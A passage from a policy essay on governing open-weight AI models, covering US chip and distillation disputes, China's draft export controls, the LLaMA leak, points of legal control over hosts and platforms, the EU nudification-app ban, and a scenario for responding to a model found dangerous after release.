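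**Chips in overseas data centres.** Chinese developers could previously use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting machines in other countries. A rule now requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. A company's latest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. The slower schedule would therefore put Moonshot's models about three months further behind the best closed models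 on average, giving defenders that much more time to prepare. They would gain less time if DeepSeek or Z.AI kept to its old schedule.

The rule's main weakness as a safety measure is that it slows harmless and dangerous models equally. It does not require Moonshot to test anything, and a company with less computing power may cut back on safety work to keep up. The rule makes more sense as a way to preserve America's lead, because delaying competitors is enough to do that.

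**Distillation.** American officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Claude Fable 5. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "Open source is not open season on American IP." Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports Moonshot's denial and calls the accusation technically weak. Notebookcheck quotes a Moonshot employee who pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July, two weeks before Kimi K3. Fable 5 had also been available for a few days in June, before the directive. Even with those extra days, Moonshot could not have done much of the training of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in the time available, but it might have used some of Fable's answers in a late round of fine-tuning. It could also have used answers from earlier Claude models.

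Closed developers can look for and ban accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions. This is one of the better points to intervene because the new model does not exist yet. Once the model is public, legal remedies are hard to find. Just Security suggests a complaint to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can exclude imports that infringe intellectual property. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers only physical goods, not digital files, so it probably could not exclude a download. Anthropic also may not own any copyright in its models' answers.

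A restriction based on distillation is also a poor substitute for a safety rule. An equally capable model that Moonshot had built without distillation would be just as useful to a hacker. Proving where the model's capabilities came from would protect Anthropic's business, but it would not help a hospital determine whether the model is safe to use.

American companies need a licence to supply goods, software or technology to a foreign company on the Entity List, but the list does not forbid Americans to download what that company gives away. A listing may therefore achieve little. The Commerce Department listed Z.AI, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A listing can still make hosts and investors nervous. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes a source who considers procurement rules, threats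 of listing and public pressure "slower and more durable" than a ban.

A ban on Chinese models in government systems would be the easiest of these proposals to enforce, because the government controls its own purchases. It is reasonable for military and intelligence systems, where a flaw that testers missed could be disastrous. The case is weaker for ordinary offices, because an agency can run a published model on its own servers without sending data to China, and an agency that excluded such models would lose tools like the one Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in.

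President Trump threatened in July to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW. Axios reports that officials worried about harming innovation stopped earlier attempts at de facto bans, but several of them have since left the White House. In early November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

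One proposal relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign commercial transactions after declaring an emergency. The act does not let the president regulate trade in "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A court might well apply it to freely available model weights. A ban would also deprive American defenders of models that attackers would keep using against them.

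Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* opposes both a ban and inaction, and recommends that the government gather evidence first. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims and focusing on the firms that provide access to models, which are often best placed to prevent misuse. Hosts are a useful point of control for the largest models.

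### China's rules for its own developers

Beijing can order Moonshot to keep a model private, which Washington cannot do, but so far Beijing has mostly encouraged open releases. Cheung and Wang attribute this to the shortage of chips, the influence that free models bring in developing countries, and the wish of Chinese agencies, banks and armed forces to run models offline, where no foreign supplier can cut them off.

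In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against reading this as a permanent commitment. President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in a July speech, but his next point was about security and controllability. China's rules on generative AI also require equal emphasis on development and security. Just Security notes that developers must already submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public in China. However, that review enforces strict controls on content and does little to assess whether someone could use the model to attack a power station.

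Some Chinese scholars want tighter limits on publishing model weights. Cheung and Wang describe a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May 2026 at a meeting held by a court within China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source technology. Advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not publish core technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would prohibit publishing any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Huang's rule would prohibit publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, since Z.AI and its partners advertised how many flaws they had found with it.

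An engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that publishing such a model changes little, because few people have the computing power to threaten China with it. That seems too optimistic about hacking, because DeepSeek V4-Pro ran the simulated network attack in the British study so cheaply.

China took a first formal step on 16 October 2026, when its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft identifies large models by criteria that include at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten place in certain unnamed assessments. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the draft would prohibit exports of core technology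 from models trained on key sensitive national data. Another EconoTimes article, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), reports proposals to prohibit exports of technology that generates malicious code and to restrict exports of technology that discovers flaws.

Under the draft, companies could sell foreign customers access to a restricted model through a website or app without a licence, but transferring the model itself abroad could require one. This is almost the reverse of American practice in June, when the Commerce Department restricted access to a hosted service but the law did not restrict published weights.

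The treatment of open weights is ambiguous. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. Kimi K3 would therefore be exempt. But a new model is not public before its first upload, and simplified licensing implies that someone must still apply for a licence. A successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro with the same 2.8 trillion parameters would meet the size test. If the ministries required a licence for the first upload, they would have a power over open releases that the American rule of 2025 did not include.

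The public comment period closed on 15 November. A separate requirement to register some transfers, including licences for use overseas, has applied since 16 October. EconoTimes also reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories have asked whether the controls cover training on foreign-owned servers abroad. If they do, Chinese developers could need permission from both Beijing and Washington to use the same rented servers.

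Companies were already keeping some models closed. ByteDance does not publish its Doubao models, and Alibaba has withheld Qwen 3 Max while releasing most of the Qwen family. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted full release and managers who wanted income from the hosted service. According to AsiaOne, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. But there has been no general retreat from open release. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, within weeks of the draft.

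### Countries that rely on Chinese models

In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the American think tank CNAS sees the October draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for openness. Other governments are watching because many of them have built on weights that someone else published. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of these projects are language models, and the developers of 40 have disclosed how they built them. Of those 40, 17 were built from scratch, 19 used an existing open-weight model, and 4 combined both approaches, so 23 depend at least partly on open weights.

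Not all of those weights are Chinese, but many governments and businesses have chosen Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Cheung and Wang report more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) expected this adoption to change which countries rely on which others for technology.

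An essay in Lawfare compares this with the telephone networks that Chinese companies built in Africa. Ethiopia needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power over its own network. The comparison is useful but overstates the danger for open models. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, Singapore could keep running, studying and improving the version it has. A country that depended on a hosted model could lose access overnight, as the EU did with Mythos.

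A country would lose access to new versions, so its model would fall further behind each year and its defenders would face attackers with newer tools. It could switch to an American model such as Amazon's Ergo, which was not far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December, but it would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests. Governments can partly protect themselves by keeping their training data and tests separate from any one model, so that they can move to another.

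Countries that supply models can also gain influence over those that depend on them. Cheung and Wang quote the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that accept free models to also accept the technical standards that come with them. American restrictions could increase China's influence. Another Just Security article argues that most governments and universities will build on open models regardless of US policy, so shutting down American releases would send them to Chinese ones.

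### Market access in return for safety tests

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model, open or closed, American or foreign, pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before it enters the American market. The government could withdraw approval if later tests found a flaw.

This is better than a ban based on nationality because it would treat a careful Chinese developer better than a careless American one and give foreign developers something to gain from testing. The American and British institutes have shown they can test such a model by publishing results for Kimi K3 four days before its weights appeared. China could hardly object in principle, because it also reviews foreign models before they enter its market.

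The proposal would still not cover private copies of a model that failed, and it may give developers only a modest incentive to pass. A Z.AI manager told an interviewer that Americans "just don't accept" the company's hosted service, which is one reason it publishes weights. A company that earns little from American users would lose little if its model failed an American test, although it may value the reputation and any licence fees from large hosts.

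Moonshot could also publish first and apply for approval later, so the rule would work better if approval took longer, or became impossible, for developers that published before testing. The rule would also have to cover American open models, which the current federal review reportedly leaves out. Otherwise the Chinese government could fairly call the rule protectionist.

### Talks between the United States and China

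Only the Chinese government can reliably stop the release of a Chinese model, so an agreement with it could achieve what American measures cannot. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI just before Xi visited Washington in September. At the summit, the two governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which set the next exchange for November.

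Neither of the quoted passages mentions open weights. Huizhong Wu of the Associated Press (2026) wrote that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions left unresolved. Just Security had hoped the dialogue would lead to a neutral international agency to test models from both countries, but that remains a distant prospect.

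An agreement on biological weapons is more plausible than a general one. An engineered virus would threaten both populations, and neither country's companies would lose many customers by withholding this one ability. People on both sides have already proposed similar measures. Huang would ban publishing weights that help with such weapons, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory tests before release.

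The two governments could each promise to test their own developers' most capable models for this danger and to delay releasing any that failed. Open weights would make cheating easier to discover, because either side could download the other's models and repeat the tests. But they could do this only after the weights were published, so the agreement would also need a way to raise concerns before release. For example, if American testers found a problem in a hosted Chinese model a week before its weights were due, they could use the incident channel to ask Beijing for a delay.

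Such an agreement would have to overcome some distrust. Sharing detailed tests for biological weapons would reveal what a government knows about making them, so the two sides might share only results or use harmless stand-in tasks. Developers in other countries would also need to join before their models caught up.

Hacking is a less promising subject for an agreement because both governments want to be able to do it themselves. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help America's National Security Agency use Mythos against adversaries. Each side would suspect the other of using a limit on open models to protect its own advantage. They might still agree to warn each other before a release that could endanger hospitals or power grids, since neither would have to give up its own tools.

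## The argument that released capabilities cannot be controlled

Many supporters and opponents of open weights agree that nobody can control a model's capabilities once its weights are public. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Copies of published weights persist.
2. Users can remove the safeguards inside the weights.
3. Anyone who is determined enough can get the weights and run them.
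4. The law cannot reach these people.
5. Control after release therefore fails.

Copies of released models persist, and people remove their safeguards. But the largest models need expensive or rented computers, and many people who misuse AI depend on websites and companies that the law can reach. Control after release could therefore reduce harms that involve many casual users, such as sexual images made without consent. It offers much less protection against an attack that one skilled person could carry out.

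### Two opposite conclusions

The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that bans are futile because a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while criminals abroad would download the weights anyway. The July industry letter on Microsoft's website (2026) also concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories still oppose a ban, so that defenders can use such models too.

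*Beyond the Binary* also starts from the fact that nobody can recall released weights, and concludes that developers should have to demonstrate safety before releasing a model. Three researchers from the think tank behind it wrote in Transformer that without better safeguards and standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wants tests before release, at least for sufficiently capable models.

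Those who call regulation futile also assume that rules applied before release would fail, for example because a developer in another country would publish a similar model. Those who want early action also assume that such rules can bind enough developers, and that the danger justifies delaying some useful models. Evidence about what happens to copies of a released model cannot settle whether these assumptions are correct.

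dri.es turns these assumptions into a test. A government should block a release only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger instead of shifting access to another country. The essay's author had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that any open-weight model met the first condition. The second condition is too strict if it ignores delay. An American regulator might know that a Chinese company will publish a similar model in three months, but three months could be enough for hospitals to repair their software.

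Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that open weights may not be sustainable in the long term but says an immediate ban is unnecessary. It predicts that closed models will stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn others and prepare. Six months is a reasonable time to fix many software flaws, but too short to develop a new vaccine.

### What followed the LLaMA leak

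The best evidence that copies persist comes from Meta's first LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download it. Within days someone had put the files on BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Someone also proposed adding the BitTorrent link to Meta's own page for the LLaMA code.

Willison (2023) reports in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that on 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that stores each weight in four bits. This shrank the smallest LLaMA model to 4 GB, and Willison ran it that night on a laptop, fast enough for ordinary use. Two days later someone had it working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, at about ten seconds per token, or 33 minutes for a 200-token letter. The day after that, someone else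 ran it on a phone at 26 seconds per token.

Stanford researchers then released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They soon took down its public chatbot because it gave false and troubling answers. They could do this because they controlled the service, but neither they nor Meta could take back the LLaMA weights.

In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that released models would "always be available to bad actors" (Hawley, 2023). They pointed out that LLaMA would write a note for a fraudster to send, posing as someone's son and asking for money, but ChatGPT refused. They asked what Meta had done to track copies of LLaMA, whether it had sent takedown notices, and whether it had considered giving researchers hosted access instead. Meta released Llama 2 to the public the following month, so the episode doesn't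 show how well a sustained effort to suppress the first model might have worked.

LLaMA was also easier to share than the largest models of 2026. Its largest version takes up 130 GB at two bytes per weight, which takes about three hours to download at 100 megabits a second. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 2,800 GB at one byte per weight and would take about two and a half days to download at the same speed, which would discourage a curious teenager but not a criminal group.

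A surviving copy of a model matters less once better models are available, and few fraudsters would choose the first LLaMA today. But better models do not make the old one safer if its own capabilities are enough to cause harm. Advice that helped someone make a virus in 2026 would still work in 2036 unless defences had improved.

The premise that safeguards can be removed also holds for most models. According to Transformer, hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with its refusals removed appeared after the release. The main exception is the safeguard of leaving certain knowledge out of the training data, which has resisted tampering in small models.

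### Who can run a dangerous model

Before LLaMA, models comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 usually needed several chips that cost at least $8,000 each, according to Willison. Smaller models have continued to catch up with larger ones. *Qwen3.6-27B* (Willison, 2026) describes an Alibaba model that takes up 55.6 GB, or 16.8 GB compressed. Alibaba reported that the model beat the company's previous open flagship, which takes up 807 GB, on all major coding tests. In August Alibaba released a successor of the same size. Willison (2026) called it excellent for a reasonably powerful laptop in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*.

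Small models still have practical limits. A programmer who writes at Pedal Assist Coding found that Qwen 3.8 gave good results on a Mac Studio desktop but took 15 to 20 times as long as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on some work. A fraudster who needs one letter can wait, but at that speed an attack on a company's network that takes a hosted model two hours would take 30 to 40, giving the company more time to notice. Small models also generally store fewer facts than large ones, and coding scores don't show that a small model knows as much virology as a large one.

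A person can rent a server to run the largest models instead of buying one. If each chip costs $3 an hour, a server with eight chips, which is enough to run Llama 3.1 405B, costs $576 a day. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs five such servers, or $2,880 a day. Many criminal groups could pay this, but they would have to rent from a company that could identify them.

| How someone runs the model | Approximate cost | Who could notice or intervene |
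|---|---|---|
| A small model on their own laptop | A few thousand dollars at most | Nobody, while it runs |
| A large model on rented servers | Hundreds or thousands of dollars a day | The cloud company and the payment company |
| A large model on their own servers | Several hundred thousand dollars or more | Chip sellers, at the time of purchase |
| A model of any size through a host | Often a few dollars per task | The host, which can see every request |

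The claim that anyone determined can run the weights is true of small models but only partly true of the largest. It becomes truer over time, because a capability that needs a rented server this year may be available on a laptop in a year or two.

### Where the law can still reach

People who run a private copy of a model leave no record with the developer, but their crimes can leave other traces. A fraud gang has to receive its victims' money, and a hacker has to connect to the victim's network. Police can investigate both without knowing which model the criminals used. However, finding the culprit afterwards is too late if the crime has killed thousands of people.

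Several kinds of company can intervene earlier.

| Point of control | What it could do | What evades it |
|---|---|---|
| Download platforms | Remove a model and its known copies, and block new uploads of the same files | BitTorrent, foreign platforms and converted files that no longer match the original |
| Cloud companies | Check customers' identities and close accounts after a credible warning | False identities, foreign clouds and privately owned computers |
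| Hosts | Filter requests, keep records and ban users | Private copies |
| Payment companies | Stop processing payments for an illegal service | Cryptocurrency and free services |
| App stores, search engines and advertisers | Make an illegal service hard to find | Direct links, private chat groups and new web addresses |
| Web infrastructure companies | Stop supplying a website with hosting, security or email | Less cooperative suppliers abroad |

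In 2022 a YouTuber fine-tuned an open model on millions of posts from an extremist message board and published it on Hugging Face, which later removed it. The removal kept the model from casual visitors, but people who had already downloaded it could keep their copies.

A cloud company could do more if it inspected what its customers run, but this would expose hospitals' patient records and other companies' secrets. A duty to verify customers' identities is easier to justify. It would help police trace crimes and might deter some people from renting servers to commit them.

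How well a ban on open-weight models would work depends on which act it prohibits. A government can enforce a ban within its borders on publishing, which binds developers, on distribution, which binds platforms and hosts, or on commercial use, which binds businesses, which have offices, accounts and auditors. Enforcing a ban on possession would require the police to search private computers for a file, and few governments would or should do that for an ordinary model.

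The law would also have to define the banned model. If it covered only the original files, a user could make a small change and claim to have a different model. If it also covered every model derived from the original, a firm might break the law without knowing it, because many models on Hugging Face have no clear record of their origins. Meyers and two co-authors asked what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. A ban would push businesses towards hosted models, which suppliers can withdraw.

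### Driving a model to the margins

MacCarthy argues that a ban can be worthwhile even if some people evade it. Governments prohibit guns, copyright infringement and sexual images of children even though some people break those laws. Outlawing a dangerous model would push it into the same underground market as stolen credit cards, where most companies and ordinary users would not look for it.

Illegal images are a better comparison for released models than guns, because a smuggler has to supply each gun separately, while people can make any number of copies from one surviving image or model file. The law has not eliminated illegal images, but it has kept them off ordinary websites and given the police grounds to act against those who share them.

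Peng replies that the few people who still get the model are the ones who matter. The strength of this reply depends on the harm. Suppose 10,000 people use a model to make sexual images of others without consent, and each has three victims. If a ban makes 90% of them stop, the number of victims falls from 30,000 to 3,000. Even if the remaining users then have six victims each, there are 24,000 fewer victims than before the ban.

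Now suppose that 20 people want to use a model for a biological attack. Eighteen are beginners, each with a 0.1% chance of success even with the model's help, and two are trained scientists with a 5% chance each. A ban stops all the beginners and neither scientist. The chance of at least one successful attack is:

without the ban: 1 − 0.999^18 × 0.95^2 = 11.4%

with the ban: 1 − 0.95^2 = 9.8%

The ban stops 90% of the would-be attackers but removes only about a seventh of the risk, so Peng's reply is right in this case. But if the model gave the beginners a 5% chance too, the risk would be 64% without the ban and 9.8% with a ban that stopped them. Keeping a model away from casual users can therefore greatly reduce the risk even when one success is enough, provided that the model helps beginners a lot and the ban deters them. Someone planning mass murder may not give up because a download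 is illegal, so most of the reduction would have to come from hiding the model.

MacCarthy relies on international cooperation to deal with companies and computers abroad, and points out that the United States and China already work together against scam centres and networks that share sexual images of children. But police forces usually start cooperating after a crime, and they would have to start earlier to prevent a biological attack.

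### The EU's ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude or sexual image. An EU ban on them took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban prohibits supplying or using an AI system that makes such images of an identifiable person without explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). It also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

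According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban applies to a provider if its system is intended to make such images, or if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces them and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. These measures may include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. They must withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them, but only attempts that need no "significant technical modification".

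This leaves room for downloadable general image models. A developer that filtered its data and trained its model to refuse could probably publish the weights lawfully, even though a skilled user could undo those measures. The regulation also takes account of open-source releases when it sets out what a provider must do after someone reports misuse. But an open licence does not make it lawful to publish a purpose-built nudification tool, because the AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited ones, as a marked-up version of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke shows.

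The same text exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from its obligations. Someone who makes these images alone on a laptop is therefore probably outside the Act and must be dealt with under national criminal law. In practice, the EU ban mainly targets the services.

The EU's ban on AI nudification has had little visible effect so far. On its first morning, nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that the one site that seemed to have gone offline was under Estonian law.

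Mantzarlis and a co-author also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person, to avoid using a real person's photograph without consent. No site rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. This is good evidence of weak safeguards, but it does not prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the picture did not exist. Mantzarlis and the co-author suggest letting testers legally use photographs that real people donate for this purpose.

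A first-day check cannot show whether the ban will work. The October figures are a baseline, and if visits from the EU are still above six million a month next summer, the ban will have failed. Enforcement has begun slowly. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools, and the Austrian Greens complained that their country had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026).

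Regulators could act through the other companies that the sites depend on. At least two sites sent photographs to a model that they labelled as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, which nobody can withdraw, but the sites also used services from Cloudflare and Google. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes a study that checked 400 web addresses and found the same dependence among 38 sites devoted to sexual deepfakes. Cloudflare was the most common hosting provider the researchers identified, Google the most common supplier of security certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail the most common email provider.

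Earlier action against such sites had mixed results. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that authorities had seized one well-known site and taken it offline in June, but in late September Google results from the site still publicly linked ten members to it. They want search engines to remove all results for a seized site automatically. They also propose duties for app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars, and want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

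The duties for intermediaries look more promising than trying to suppress the image models. Anyone with a good laptop and some skill can already make such images at home, yet websites that make them with a few clicks get millions of visits. This suggests that many users want convenience, and some would probably stop if the websites disappeared. Those who continued could still seriously harm the people they targeted.

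### A model found dangerous after three months

Suppose a company tests a model competently and publishes its weights in March. In June a university team finds that a cheap modification makes the model very good at attacking a program that 5,000 hospitals use. The modified model also reliably helps beginners make a dangerous virus.

The team should first tell the developer and the government in private. A public warning or the sudden removal of the model's page would show attackers which model to download. Software projects have a routine for this. According to dri.es, Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw secret until it has prepared a fix, then publishes the fix and a warning together. For a model, the secret period would have to be short, perhaps a week, because more people download the weights every day.

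The government could use that week to alert the hospital program's maker, the largest hosts and the companies that make DNA to order. It could then order the American or European platforms under its jurisdiction to remove the model, and ask other governments to do the same. Police and intelligence services could watch for people who advertised the modified version or asked for it.

Hugging Face could remove the original model and every version that names it as a parent, and search for unlabelled copies. A developer that had used a download form could ask everyone who filled it in to delete the file. Most companies would probably agree, although a permissive licence such as MIT would not clearly oblige them to. Hosts could block the dangerous requests or stop serving the model, which would immediately cut off people without the hardware to run it.

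The number of hospitals at risk depends on how quickly they are repaired. The program's maker could use the modified model to search the program's code, fix the flaws it found and send out an update. If half of the unprotected hospitals install the update in each four-week period, 625 of the 5,000 are still exposed after twelve weeks. If half install it in each two-week period, only 78 are. Automatic updates and spare staff would therefore do more to protect hospitals than a complete takedown of the model, and they would also help against attackers who used a different model.

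The virus is harder to deal with, because people's immune systems can't be updated the way software can. One of the best remaining defences is DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and refuse suspicious orders. Screening can help because even a person with perfect advice may still need the material. Transformer calls for more rigorous screening. Screening cannot stop everyone, since an attacker might find a supplier that does not screen, own a machine that makes DNA, or get a sample of the organism elsewhere.

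If screening was already compulsory in June, the government could tell companies within days which orders to examine more closely; otherwise, it would have to rely on volunteers while legislators wrote a law. A government can also use disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment and factories that can make vaccines quickly after a dangerous release, but it has to build most of these defences beforehand.

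Transformer suggests that specialists in each field should lead this work together with the institutes that test AI models. Its examples are the scientific board that advises the international chemical weapons organisation on new technologies, and NATO's centre for cyber defence. Such bodies could tell the institutes which abilities to test for, and the institutes could warn them when a model is close to having one.

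These defences also work against foreign models, stolen closed models and attackers who use no AI. But hospitals, DNA companies and taxpayers pay most of the cost, while the developer decides when to publish. A developer that relies on these defences to justify a release should at least have to show that they exist, and governments could ask the companies with the most capable models to help pay for them.
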